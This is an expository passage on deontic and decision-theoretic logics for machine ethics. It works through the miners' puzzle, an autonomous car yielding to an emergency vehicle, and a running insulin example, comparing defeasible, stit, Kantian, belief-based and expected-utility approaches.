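Treating norms as rules suits legal texts, and the DAPRECO knowledge base encodes much of the European Union's data protection regulation this way. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an obligation is then the output of a rule and not a statement, so it is unclear how to place one inside a larger statement such as "Carla believes that Hal ought to pay". This is a problem for any model that has to combine duties with beliefs.

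### Exceptions and permissions

So far we have treated Hal as a wrongdoer, but his emergency may give him permission to take the insulin. In standard deontic logic, permission is just the absence of a prohibition, so it can't distinguish what the rules expressly allow from what they never mention. For example, before any law addressed the matter, it may have been legally undecided whether a website could store people's search data. Standard deontic logic can't represent this gap because it classes every act as obligatory, forbidden or optional.

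*Defeasible deontic logic* gives explicit permissions a job to do. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to encode laws for robots, defines a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a relation saying which rules take priority over which. Some rules are strict, and others are *defeasible*, meaning that a conflicting rule with higher priority can defeat them. With e for "Hal's life is in danger", his case might be:

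A: always ⇒ O¬t

B: e ⇒ Pt

C: t ⇒ Or

with B taking priority over A.

If e is a fact, B defeats A and Hal may take the insulin. If he does, C requires him to pay. Before anyone learned of the emergency, A would have applied, so a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in standard deontic logic. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) develop several kinds of permission that work like rule B, including ordered series of permissions that set a prohibition aside.

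The choice between this encoding and the earlier one is a moral choice. If payment is a contrary-to-duty obligation, Hal has done wrong and must make up for it. Under rule B, he has done nothing wrong but still owes the money, which is close to Coleman's view that Hal infringes Carla's right without violating it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether Hal did wrong, and a modeller who only copies out "do not take" and "if you take, pay" leaves that question open.

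*Dyadic obligations* (2024) says that ranking worlds handles both violated duties and duties that allow exceptions, but the philosopher John Horty has raised an objection to the claim about exceptions, which Parent (2026) takes up in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*. In Horty's example, etiquette forbids eating with your fingers but requires it if you are served asparagus. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in all the best asparagus-worlds, then no asparagus-world can be among the best, and it follows that you ought not to be served asparagus. The same argument, applied to a rule that Hal must take the insulin in an emergency, implies that there ought to be no emergency, which sounds harmless only because emergencies happen to be bad.

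Parent's remedy begins with a test for when a specific duty is an exception to a general one. It must meet three conditions:

- The two duties require incompatible things, given the fixed facts.
- The specific duty's condition entails the general duty's condition, but not the reverse.
- The specific duty's condition can hold while the general duty is obeyed.

The third condition separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. Hal's life can be in danger while he leaves the insulin alone, so "take it in an emergency" is an exception. Nobody can kill while obeying "do not kill", so "if you kill, kill gently" is not an exception, and someone who kills gently has still broken the general duty. The test also gives the right answer for a case in *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), where one ought not to kill the dog Fido but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. Fido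 can attack a child without anyone killing him, so the duty to kill him in that case is an exception.

Parent then ranks worlds twice, by how good they are and by how normal they are. A world in which diners eat asparagus with their fingers counts as no worse than one with no asparagus and clean hands, so asparagus is not forbidden. Whether an obligation holds depends only on comparing the most normal relevant worlds, so the ban on fingers still holds at ordinary dinners. The duty to put a napkin on your lap, which asparagus doesn't affect, also applies at asparagus dinners, as it should. But the modeller has to supply statements about what is normal, such as "asparagus is not usually served", and Parent's logic no longer always allows two duties to be combined into one.

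Besides specificity, priority can depend on the order in which people state norms, as in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026). If someone tells a hospital robot never to enter patients' rooms and later tells it to enter room 4 at noon, the second instruction becomes an exception. In the reverse order, the general ban cancels the earlier instruction. Neither specificity nor order depends on what a rule is for. A narrow or recent rule can protect something trivial, so if priorities are meant to put life above property, someone has to write that priority in.

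### Living with a dilemma

Priorities can't resolve every conflict, because two duties, such as two promises, may be equally serious. Brian Chellas's *minimal deontic logic* allows both duties to stand. The model gives each world a list of obligatory propositions instead of a set of acceptable worlds, and Oφ is true at a world if φ is on its list. Both j and ¬j can be on the list. The logic has no rule for combining separate duties, so O(j ∧ ¬j) can't be derived from them and explosion doesn't follow.

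Dropping the merging rule also removes the contradiction in Hal's case, because O¬t and O(¬t → ¬r) no longer produce O¬r, and the duty to pay remains. But it blocks some conclusions that should follow. Say someone who has made the two promises about Jones ought to visit Tom, and ought to bring him a letter if they visit. They plainly ought to bring the letter, but the weaker logic doesn't yield that conclusion, even though Tom has nothing to do with Jones. Adaptive logics are meant to recover it by suspending the merging rule only for duties that actually conflict.

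*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) builds on a deliberately small part of Chellas's logic, in which obligations and prohibitions can apply only to simple statements, not compound ones. This restriction avoids Ross's paradox because "mail or burn the letter" can't be an obligation. Weights on the norms handle exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, and norms can depend on what the agent believes.

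### Adding the agent's choices

None of these logics represents who has to act. O¬t is about a state of affairs, and Hal appears only in the English gloss. *Stit logic*, short for "sees to it that", adds an operator [h], so that [h]φ means "Hal sees to it that φ". It models time as a tree that branches into possible futures. At each moment an agent's options divide those futures into groups, and a choice narrows them to one group without settling which future in it will happen. The formula [h]φ is true if φ holds in every future that Hal's choice leaves open. Some versions also require that φ was not bound to happen anyway.

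Let p be "Carla keeps her insulin". A modeller can now separate duties that ordinary language runs together:

- O¬[h]¬p: Hal ought not to see to it that she loses it.
- O[h]p: Hal ought to see to it that she keeps it.
- ¬O[h]p: Hal has no duty to see to it that she keeps it.

The first duty keeps Hal's hands off the insulin. The second may also require him to guard it against burglars.

These formulas assume that "Hal ought to do something" means "it ought to be that Hal does it". Horty attacks this assumption with the example of a gambler who has $5 and can either keep it or bet it. If he bets, he ends up with $10 or nothing. The best possible future is the one in which he bets and wins, so it ought to be that he bets. But if he has no information about the odds, nobody would say that he ought to bet.

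Hal's table has the same structure. The best outcome is that he takes the insulin and Carla has a spare dose. If only the best futures count, he ought to take it even if a spare is very unlikely. Horty instead compares actions across the circumstances the agent doesn't control. One action beats another if it does at least as well in all of them and better in some, and an agent ought to bring about whatever every unbeaten action guarantees. In the table, taking the insulin is much better if Carla has a spare and slightly worse if she doesn't. Neither action beats the other, so Hal has no duty either way. If he had known that Carla had a spare, only that case would have counted, and he would have had a duty to take the insulin.

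Stit logic thus fixes a different fault from the others. Its obligation operator still satisfies K and D, so Ross's letter, the two promises and Hal's debt cause the same problems as before unless the modeller adds another fix.

### Duties to act for a purpose

In all these systems, two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances get the same verdict. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that this leaves out why they did it. Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic is based on Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one can also will as a universal law. A *maxim* here is a plan of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". A moral norm has the form

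X(For(φ₁, φ₂)), where X is Perm, Imp or Obl.

The formula means that doing φ₁ for the purpose φ₂ is permissible, impermissible or obligatory. φ₁ states that an agent does or omits something, and φ₂ describes the state of affairs the agent aims for.

A plan is impermissible if the agent cannot, without contradiction, will both the plan and a world in which everyone with the same purpose acts the same way. The logic applies this test instead of using a list of forbidden acts. In Olson's main example, Karli wants to get travel money from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The proof uses three background facts: someone else also wants travel money; a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it; and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. In a world where everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise, nobody believes such promises, so Karli's promise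 can't get her the money. This contradicts what she wills by acting on her plan, which is that the promise does get her the money.

Whether a physical act is permitted can depend on its purpose. Karli may not cut Jan with a knife to eliminate a rival for a job. But Olson argues that if Karli is a surgeon, she may cut Jan, with Jan's consent, to save Jan's life, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did the same. A system with only a rule against harm would need someone to add an exception for surgery.

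However, the test's result depends heavily on the background facts. Taken literally, the third one means that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic needs words like "most". The test also relies on someone else to describe the action, and "Karli destroys a collection of cells" may pass where "Karli murders Jan" fails. Hal's plan to take insulin in order to live raises a related problem. Olson leaves conditions out of maxims to stop agents from tailoring them to get the answer they want, so the universal version covers everyone who wants to live, not just diabetics who have lost their supply.

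The definition of obligation needs repair too. An act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. From the result that Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, Olson derives that she must help someone, but the formula requires her to help someone *in order to have leisure*. Worse, the definition can make an act obligatory that the logic has proved impermissible. Suppose the model includes the fact that refraining from a false promise doesn't bring Karli travel money. Refraining for the sake of travel money then fails the test because it can't achieve its purpose, so making the false promise for travel money becomes obligatory.

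### Whether deontic logic can serve an ethics of consequences

Kant's ethics seems a natural match for deontic logic, the logic of duty. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) hold that deontic logics suit ethical systems built on laws, with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, but not consequentialist systems, which judge acts by their results.

Their own survey contains a counterexample. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues encoded Horty's utilitarian version of stit logic, in which the value of the possible futures determines what agents ought to do, in a theorem prover called Athena. In their hospital example, one patient depends on life support and another needs very expensive pain medication. Two artificial agents can end the first patient's life support to provide organs for five other people, and can delay the second patient's medication to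 save money. The language of obligation can express all the candidate ethical codes, from a harsh utilitarian one that requires both actions to a benevolent one that requires neither, and the prover helps decide which code the agents should follow.

The definition of O doesn't specify what makes one world better than another. A modeller can rank worlds by how few rules people break in them or by how much suffering they contain, and the logic works the same way. The claim by Dyoub and colleagues is therefore too strong if it means that deontic logic can't base duties on consequences.

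It is right on the narrower point that a ranking of outcomes can't show how large a risk is worth taking, which many consequentialists want to know. Horty's comparison permits Hal either to take the insulin or to leave it, whatever the chance that Carla has no spare. By the figures in his table, when that chance is 0.1, taking the insulin has an expected disutility of 15, against 100 for leaving it. A consequentialist would find it easy to choose taking the insulin, but the logic can't support that conclusion unless probabilities are added to it.

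## Duties that depend on what the agent knows or believes

Under Horty's comparison, Hal may either take the insulin or leave it. The comparison also allows more than one action in another case, where most people think only one is right.

### The miners' puzzle

Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and floodwater is rising. Their rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and think the two are equally likely. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but then all the water will run into the other and drown anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts will fill halfway, and only the miner lowest down will drown.

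| Miners saved | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block A** | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Block B** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Block neither** | 9 | 9 | 9 |

No row is at least as good as another in both columns, so Horty's comparison gives the rescuers no duty, but most people judge that the rescuers ought to block neither. If the rescuers learn that the miners are in A, they ought to block A, which saves all ten. The value of a life hasn't changed, so only the new information changes their duty.

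The rescuers also know that blocking neither shaft is objectively suboptimal, because blocking the one the miners are in would save one more life. An agent can therefore have a duty to do something it knows is not the best action given the facts. This rules out the view that an agent facing uncertainty should guess which action is objectively optimal and do that.

### An argument that goes wrong

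Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, turn the case into a paradox. All four of these statements seem true:

1. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A.
3. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.
4. The miners are in A or in B.

But lines 2 to 4 seem to imply that either the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts line 1. Zucchi sets out the steps in *Language and logic*. Suppose the miners are in A. Then the rescuers ought to block A, by line 2 and *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". It follows that either they ought to block A or they ought to block B. The same conclusion follows if the miners are in B, so it seems to hold in either case.

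In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane reject modus ponens for such sentences. In their view, "ought" depends on a body of information, and an "if" clause temporarily adds to it. Line 2 is true because blocking A is best once the information includes "the miners are in A". If the miners are in A but nobody knows it, the information doesn't include this, so no duty to block A follows. They admit that giving up such a basic rule may look "a bit like killing the baby to save the bathwater", but argue that most ordinary uses of the rule still work. People who reason from "the miners are in A" usually do so because they have found out that it is true.

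Willer replies in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that the puzzle can be solved without giving up modus ponens. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports fairly broad agreement that the right notion of logical consequence avoids the challenge. On one such notion, an argument is valid if anyone who accepts its premises must accept its conclusion. Modus ponens is then valid, because accepting that the miners are in A adds this to one's information. Reasoning by cases is invalid, because the rescuers accept "A or B" without accepting either half. Charlow nevertheless offers a new counterexample to modus ponens, which he sums up in his abstract as "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking." The counterexample involves dominance reasoning, which recommends whatever does better in every case. Such reasoning can go wrong when the action affects how likely the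 cases are, as smoking affects the likelihood of disease.

Dowell argues in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals* that context determines what "ought" means. The "ought" in line 1 can then refer to what the rescuers know now, and the one in line 2 to what they would know if they learned where the miners were, so the lines don't conflict. A contextualist has to explain why an adviser who knows that the miners are in A seems to disagree with the rescuers when saying "no, you ought to block A", because both can be right if each means "ought given what I know".

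Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, separates two claims in Kolodny and MacFarlane's account: that words like "ought" are essentially relative to information, and that modus ponens fails for them. Someone building a machine needs the first claim but can stay neutral on the second, because all these solutions block the same conclusion. The danger comes from software that splits an unknown fact into cases, as some versions of input/output logic do. Given the norms "if A, block A" and "if B, block B" and the input "A or B", they return a duty to block one shaft or the other, which could kill all ten miners.

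### Duty as the highest expected score

Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic derives the duty to block neither shaft from the rescuers' information. Each possible world has a whole-number desirability score. In the miners' case, a world specifies where the miners are and how many survive, and its score is the number of survivors. The rescuers start with six worlds, which combine shaft A or B with 10, 9 or 0 survivors.

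An action works like a piece of news, because it removes every world that couldn't result from it. Blocking A leaves one world where the miners are in A and all ten survive, and another where they are in B and none do. Blocking neither leaves two worlds with nine survivors each. The agent then averages the scores of the remaining worlds:

expected score of a = (sum of the scores of the worlds left after a) ÷ (number of those worlds).

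The expected score is 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither. The formula O(a | φ) means that the agent ought to do a under the assumption that φ. It is true if φ holds after a and no alternative has a higher expected score. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. If they learn that the miners are in A, only three of the six worlds remain, and blocking A scores 10.

The condition φ has to be true after the action, but unlike the "if" in the puzzle, it doesn't change which worlds go into the average. Before the rescuers learn anything, O(block A | the miners are in A) is false, since blocking A still scores only 5. To express line 2, a modeller has to say that the rescuers would have a duty to block A after learning that the miners are in A. If two actions tie for the highest score, the agent has a duty to do each of them, even if it can't do both. Cignarale accepts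 this because many deontic logics allow conflicting obligations, but it would be more natural to let the agent choose freely between two equally good options.

A more serious limitation is that every world counts equally, because Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work. The result can therefore depend on how finely the modeller describes the situation. Suppose the modeller divides shaft B into ten sections, each with its own set of worlds, but leaves shaft A whole. Blocking B now leaves eleven possible worlds and saves all ten miners in ten of them, an average of 100 ÷ 11, or about 9.1. This is more than 9, so the rescuers acquire a duty to block B even though they have learned nothing about where the miners are. A modeller can use this effect deliberately to represent a chance of 0.1 by one world in ten, but must then match the number of worlds to the probabilities from the start.

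One of the logic's printed axioms also needs correcting. Cignarale's completeness proof uses *reduction axioms*, which are equivalences for rewriting any formula about duties as one that doesn't contain the duty operator. The axiom for negated conditions, as it appears in the soundness proof, is

O(a | ¬φ) ↔ pre(a) ∧ ¬O(a | φ),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and pre(a) means that the agent can do a. This conflicts with the definition of O whenever an action is possible but not optimal. Take blocking A, with its score of 5 against 9, and let φ be "it is raining". The rescuers have no duty to block A on any condition, so the left side is false. But they can block A, and O(block A | it is raining) is false, so the right side is true. A theorem prover that used this axiom could derive a duty to block A from the fact that blocking A is possible and not best.

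The logic already contains what the repair needs, an *expectation atom* e(a), which is true if no alternative to a has a higher expected score. The corrected axiom is

O(a | ¬φ) ↔ pre(a) ∧ ¬O(a | φ) ∧ e(a).

Both sides of the corrected axiom are false for any action that isn't optimal, and they have the same truth value for any action that is. The printed proof includes the expectation atom until the last step, which omits it. The right side is still simpler than the left by Cignarale's measure of complexity, so the method of rewriting formulas still works.

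### The emergency vehicle and the cyclist

Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni, in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, start from norms and give each a weight for how serious it is to break. "Doxastic" means "concerning belief". In their example, an autonomous car believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind. It should move right to let the vehicle pass, but there may be a cyclist on that side. With r for "the car moves right", e for "an emergency vehicle is approaching" and c for "a cyclist is to the right", the norms are:

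- O(r | e), with weight 1: move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- F(r | c), with weight 2: do not move right if a cyclist is there.

The car has no belief about whether there is a cyclist. Staying put breaks the duty to make way and costs 1 whether or not there is one. Moving right costs 2 if there is a cyclist and nothing otherwise. Engesser and Ciabattoni define the subjective cost of a decision as its highest cost in any situation compatible with the agent's beliefs. The subjective cost is therefore 2 for moving right and 1 for staying put, so the subjectively optimal decision is to stay put. The objectively optimal decision is to move right if there is no cyclist and to stay put if there is one.

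Under an expected-cost rule, the car's choice depends on the chance q of a cyclist. Moving right has an expected cost of 2q, which is less than the cost of 1 for staying put whenever q is below one half. If the chance of a cyclist is 1 in 100, the car should move right, whereas under the worst-case rule it should still stay put. Raising the weight of the cyclist norm from 2 to 1,000 changes nothing under the worst-case rule, but it lowers the threshold for staying put under the expected-cost rule from one half to 1 in 1,000.

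Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the situations an agent can't rule out need not be equally likely. That is a good objection to counting them equally, as Cignarale does, but not to weighting them by their actual probabilities. The table compares the three rules, with the chance of a cyclist and the chance that Carla has no spare dose each set at 0.1.

| | Worst case | Equal average | Average by probability |
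|---|---|---|---|
| **Miners** | Block neither (9 saved, against 0) | Block neither (9 saved, against 5) | Block neither (9 saved, against 5) |
| **Car** | Stay put (cost 1, against 2) | Tie (cost 1 either way) | Move right (cost 0.2, against 1) |
| **Hal** | Leave the insulin (cost 100, against 105) | Take it (cost 55, against 100) | Take it (cost 15, against 100) |

All three rules give the same answer about the miners, so that puzzle can't show which rule a machine should use. They give different answers in Hal's case. Under the worst-case rule, he leaves the insulin and dies even if the chance that Carla has no spare is one in a million. Under the equal average, he takes it even if that chance is 99 in 100, although by the figures in his table he should leave it once the chance passes 95 in 100. A worst-case rule makes sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the agent has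 an option with a tolerable worst result. Hal has no such option, and a car with working sensors can usually estimate the probability that a cyclist is there.

### Norms about belief

A norm can also refer directly to what the agent believes. Let Bc mean "the car believes a cyclist is there" and B̂c mean "the car cannot rule out a cyclist". Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic distinguishes

F(r | Bc) from F(r | B̂c).

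A car with no belief about the cyclist may move right under F(r | Bc), but not under F(r | B̂c). The two norms also create different incentives to look. A car that never looks to its right never believes that a cyclist is there, so it can never break F(r | Bc). Under F(r | B̂c), the same car would have to look before it could move right.

A norm can apply to the car even if the car doesn't believe it. If F(r | B̂c) is in force and the car can't rule out a cyclist, moving right is forbidden, but the car can only work this out if it also believes the norm. In this logic, agents always know what they believe and what they don't. This assumption is controversial for people, but Engesser and Ciabattoni defend it for machines that have consistent beliefs, full access to them and perfect reasoning about them.

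When norms refer to beliefs in this way, subjective and objective optimality can coincide. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that they do if every available decision is consistent with the facts and norms in the model and two further conditions hold. A problem is *local* if each norm meets three requirements:

- The agent either decides whether the norm exists or has a definite belief about whether it does.
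- The agent either decides whether to do what the norm requires or forbids, or has a definite belief about whether that thing is the case.
- The norm's condition, if it has one, refers only to the agent's own beliefs.

A problem is *truthful* if the agent has no false beliefs about matters outside its control. If a problem is local, each decision has the same cost in every situation compatible with the agent's beliefs, so the worst-case rule makes no difference and standard optimisation software can find the best decision. If the problem is also truthful, this cost is the objective cost.

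Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite the norms to meet the conditions in the car's case. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming *and can rule out a cyclist*, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. Each norm now has weight 1. Suppose there is no cyclist, but the car doesn't know this. Staying put breaks neither norm, so it is now both subjectively and objectively optimal. Under the original norms, moving right was objectively optimal given the same road and beliefs.

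The rewriting therefore closes the gap by changing what counts as compliance. The emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, but this no longer violates any norm. Truthfulness doesn't prevent this, because it excludes false beliefs but not missing ones. A car with its side sensors switched off has no belief about cyclists, so it can meet both conditions and score perfectly by never moving over. The rewriting also hides a value judgment. The original weights made the danger to a cyclist twice as serious as blocking an emergency vehicle. In the new wording, any possibility of a cyclist, however small, cancels the duty to make way, so the weights no longer affect this choice.

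It still makes sense to base norms on the agent's beliefs, because a driver can't follow an instruction that depends on something they can't detect, and blaming them for breaking it would be unfair. Belief-based norms are suitable for guiding the car and for judging its decisions. Its makers also need the original norms, because they can't otherwise count the times the car stayed put for no good reason, and that count can show that it needs better sensors.

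### Three duties for one anaesthetist

A single model can include both objective and belief-based duties. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) extends Horty's stit logic to do this. Its example is based on the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has fasted for at least eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the anaesthetist relies on an incorrect chart and gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies.

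A safe anaesthetic has a value of 1, withholding it has a value of 0, and the patient's death has a value of −1. The anaesthetist's duty depends on how she compares the two actions:

- *Objective duty* compares them given the facts. The patient has eaten, so she ought to withhold the anaesthetic.
- *Subjective duty* compares them in every situation she can't rule out. Giving it is better if the patient hasn't eaten and worse if the patient has, so she has no duty either way.
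- *Doxastic duty* weights each situation by the probability she assigns to it. If she thinks the chance that the patient has eaten is p, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. She ought to give it if p is below one half.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use "subjective" narrowly, for duties based on knowledge without probabilities. Their doxastic duty is closer to what "subjectively optimal" usually means. In their logic, an agent always knows its doxastic duties and can always knowingly fulfil them, so these duties can guide its choices. The anaesthetist's objective duty can't guide her, because she doesn't know she has it.

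The model can also support an excuse, because it includes conditional beliefs, which are what an agent would believe after learning something. After reading in the mistaken chart that the patient had not eaten, the anaesthetist would believe that she objectively ought to give the anaesthetic. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take this belief, together with her doxastic duty and her ignorance of the meal, as a good reason to excuse her. If she had learned about the meal instead, she would have believed that the anaesthetic would kill the patient, which suggests that her information was at fault and not her values. They treat conditional probability as basic because the usual definition would require dividing by zero when an agent learns something it had given zero probability, and the model can represent this case too.

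Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's formula for expected value needs care because it uses the probabilities the agent would have *given that it takes the action*. Suppose that giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient hasn't eaten, and that both are worth 0 if the patient has. Giving it is at least as good in either case, so the anaesthetist's subjective duty is to give it. Now suppose she puts the chance that the patient has eaten at 0.9 if she gives the anaesthetic and 0.1 if she withholds it. Giving it then has an expected value of 0.2 and withholding it 0.9, so her doxastic duty is to withhold it. Their proof that the two duties can conflict uses these values with different probabilities. But her choice can't change whether the patient ate before admission. A modeller can avoid the problem by giving the meal the same probability whichever action she takes.

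### Duties to know and to tell

Some duties begin only when an agent learns a particular fact, and other people may have a duty to tell the agent that fact. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, describe a doctor, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma has no obligation to treat Sam while she doesn't know he is ill, but she acquires one when his daughter Ann tells her. Ann therefore had an obligation to tell her.

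In their model, a *history* is a complete sequence of events, and each history has a value. An agent sees only some of the events and knows whatever is true in every history that fits what it has seen. An action is *good* if all the best ways for events to continue include it. Writing G(a) for "a is good" and K for "the agent knows that", they define

the agent is obliged to do a if and only if K G(a).

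Treating Sam may already be good before Ann arrives, but Uma doesn't know that. What she learns from Ann depends on which histories the model allows. If Ann reports an illness only when it has happened, Uma knows from her message that Sam is ill. If the model includes histories where Ann lies, Uma can't be certain, and the message creates no obligation in this strict sense. In both cases, the message doesn't change Sam's health. Grossi and colleagues (2021) build on Uma's case with a logic in which either new information or changed circumstances can alter an obligation.

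Few agents in real life have knowledge this certain, so Pacuit and colleagues also define *default obligations*, which replace knowledge with justified belief. Uma is about to give a hospital patient drug d, which usually works better than an alternative, d′. She has a default obligation to give d until she learns that the patient is allergic to it. Rebecca, a nurse, knows about both the allergy and Uma's plan, so she is obliged to tell Uma about the allergy.

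Cignarale puts numbers on a similar case, in which Alice gives the drug and her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. Drug d scores 100 without the allergy and 0 with it, and d′ scores 40 either way. Alice can't rule out either possibility, so d averages 50 and she ought to give it. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, d's score drops to 0 and Alice ought to give d′.

Bethany's duty to speak is harder to derive than this suggests. When she chooses, she can't rule out either drug, so her expected score is (0 + 40) ÷ 2 = 20 whether she speaks or not. Because the options tie, staying silent is also a duty under Cignarale's definition. Cignarale gets the intended result by including Alice's knowledge of the allergy in the condition on Bethany's duty. Only speaking can satisfy that condition. A simpler way is to let Bethany predict that Alice will choose the drug that is best given Alice's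 information. Speaking then leads to d′, which scores 40, and silence leads to d, which scores 0.

Ignorance doesn't excuse an agent that has a duty to know. In another example from Pacuit and colleagues, a patient called Mary has a heart attack in a hospital that is obliged to know about her condition at all times. Pacuit and colleagues leave this duty outside their formal model, but say the hospital must set up procedures, with rewards and punishments, so that its staff learn what they need to know and behave as if they shared the same values.

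Under the definition K G(a), the rescuers in the miners' case have no obligation, because they don't know which action is good. If the miners are in A, every best continuation includes blocking A, and if they are in B, every best continuation includes blocking B. Blocking neither isn't good in either case, and under the model's definition of permission it isn't even permitted. Knowing which action is best is a much stricter requirement than finding the action that is best given what one knows, and only the weaker requirement gives the right answer for the miners.

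The same strictness affects Pacuit and colleagues' best-known example, the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. They rely on a report that at least 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack and did nothing, a figure that later researchers have disputed. In the best histories someone calls the police, but it needn't be any particular neighbour. So no neighbour has even a default obligation to call, although as a group they ought to act. This may describe how the neighbours reasoned, but it is a poor guide to what they should have done. Since an unnecessary call does almost no harm and the lack of a call may lead to a death, expected value implies that a neighbour who sees even a small chance that nobody else has called ought to call.

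### Judging someone who knew something else

An agent may have to judge other agents, for example before cooperating with them, and it may not know what they knew. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a procedure that an agent can use to judge itself and others. The agent works out from its beliefs and desires which actions are possible and which it wants. It uses its moral values and rules to identify the moral actions. It then applies a ranked list of ethical principles to reconcile these results and select the rightful actions.

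To judge another agent, it runs the same procedure and checks whether the other's action is among the results. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three levels of information:

- In a *blind* judgment, it uses only its own beliefs, values and principles.
- In a *partially informed* judgment, it replaces some of these with the other agent's. It may know the other's beliefs and desires, or its moral values and rules, or its ethical principles.
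- In a *fully informed* judgment, it replaces all of them.

The procedure was tested on a small program about Robin Hood. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person, and his rightful action is to give to Paul. Little John gives to Peter instead. In a blind judgment, Robin finds Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin repeats the judgment using Little John's beliefs but keeps his own values, he finds the same gift ethical.

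An agent making a blind judgment can therefore mistake a difference in information for a difference in values. Robin also judges harshly in this program. He calls every action unethical except the one he ranks highest, so Little John would fail even if he waited and harmed nobody.

More information doesn't always produce a better judgment. A fully informed judgment applies the judged agent's own standards, so a cruel agent passes if it follows its cruel principles. A judge who borrows only the other agent's beliefs avoids this problem, but also excuses an agent that should have checked those beliefs. Robin, for example, would approve of Little John's gift even if Little John had never tried to find out who was poor. Judging the hospital only by its beliefs would likewise excuse it for not noticing Mary's heart attack.

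The choice between these forms of judgment matters when agents remember the results. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* presents a model in which each agent uses such judgments to form an image of how ethically the others behave, and bases cooperation on that image. If the judgments are blind, an agent with good values and an inaccurate map could get the same bad reputation as one that doesn't care whom it harms, even though a better map would correct the first agent's behaviour.

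## Weighing values with numbers when outcomes are uncertain

Better information might improve some of an agent's judgments, but agents often have to act without it. An agent that can assign probabilities to what it doesn't know and numbers to what it values can average the value of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The averaging is easy, but people disagree about which numbers to use and whether some values should be left out of the average.

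### Expected utility over several values

With several values, each outcome o gets a score uᵢ(o) on each value i, and each value gets a weight wᵢ. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · [w₁u₁(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)], summed over the outcomes o,

where P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. In Hal's case, the values are his life, Carla's life and her property, with weights of 100, 100 and 5. An outcome scores −1 on a value that it damages and 0 otherwise. If p is the chance that Carla has no spare dose, taking the insulin costs 100p + 5 and leaving it costs 100. With p at 0.1, this gives the familiar 15 against 100, and the verdict flips when p exceeds 0.95.

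Keeping the values separate shows how much the verdict depends on each weight. Hal should take the insulin whenever

weight of his life > p × weight of Carla's life + weight of property.

When p is 0.1, the weight of Carla's life would have to exceed 950 to reverse the verdict, or the weight of property would have to exceed 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 90. People who disagree widely about the weights can therefore agree about what Hal should do. When p is 0.9, the expected loss from taking the insulin is 95, and raising the weight of property from 5 to 11 is enough to reverse the verdict.

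### Acting more than once

Most agents make a series of choices, each of which affects the next. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after doing a in s, and a reward R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. A *policy* π picks an action in each state, and its value is the expected total of its rewards:

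V(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent looks for the best policy by trial and error. For each state s and action a, it usually learns a number Q(s, a) that estimates the total reward from doing a in s and acting well afterwards.

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent can't see the state. It keeps a probability for each state and updates these after each observation, since observations depend on the state. Suppose Hal finds an empty insulin box, and that such boxes are three times as common in homes without a spare dose. The odds that Carla has no spare rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. The expected loss from taking the insulin is now 30, still far below 100. To raise the probability above 0.95 from the original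 odds of 1:9, the evidence would have to be more than 171 times as likely without a spare as with one. An agent can also accept some loss to make an observation if the result might change what it does.

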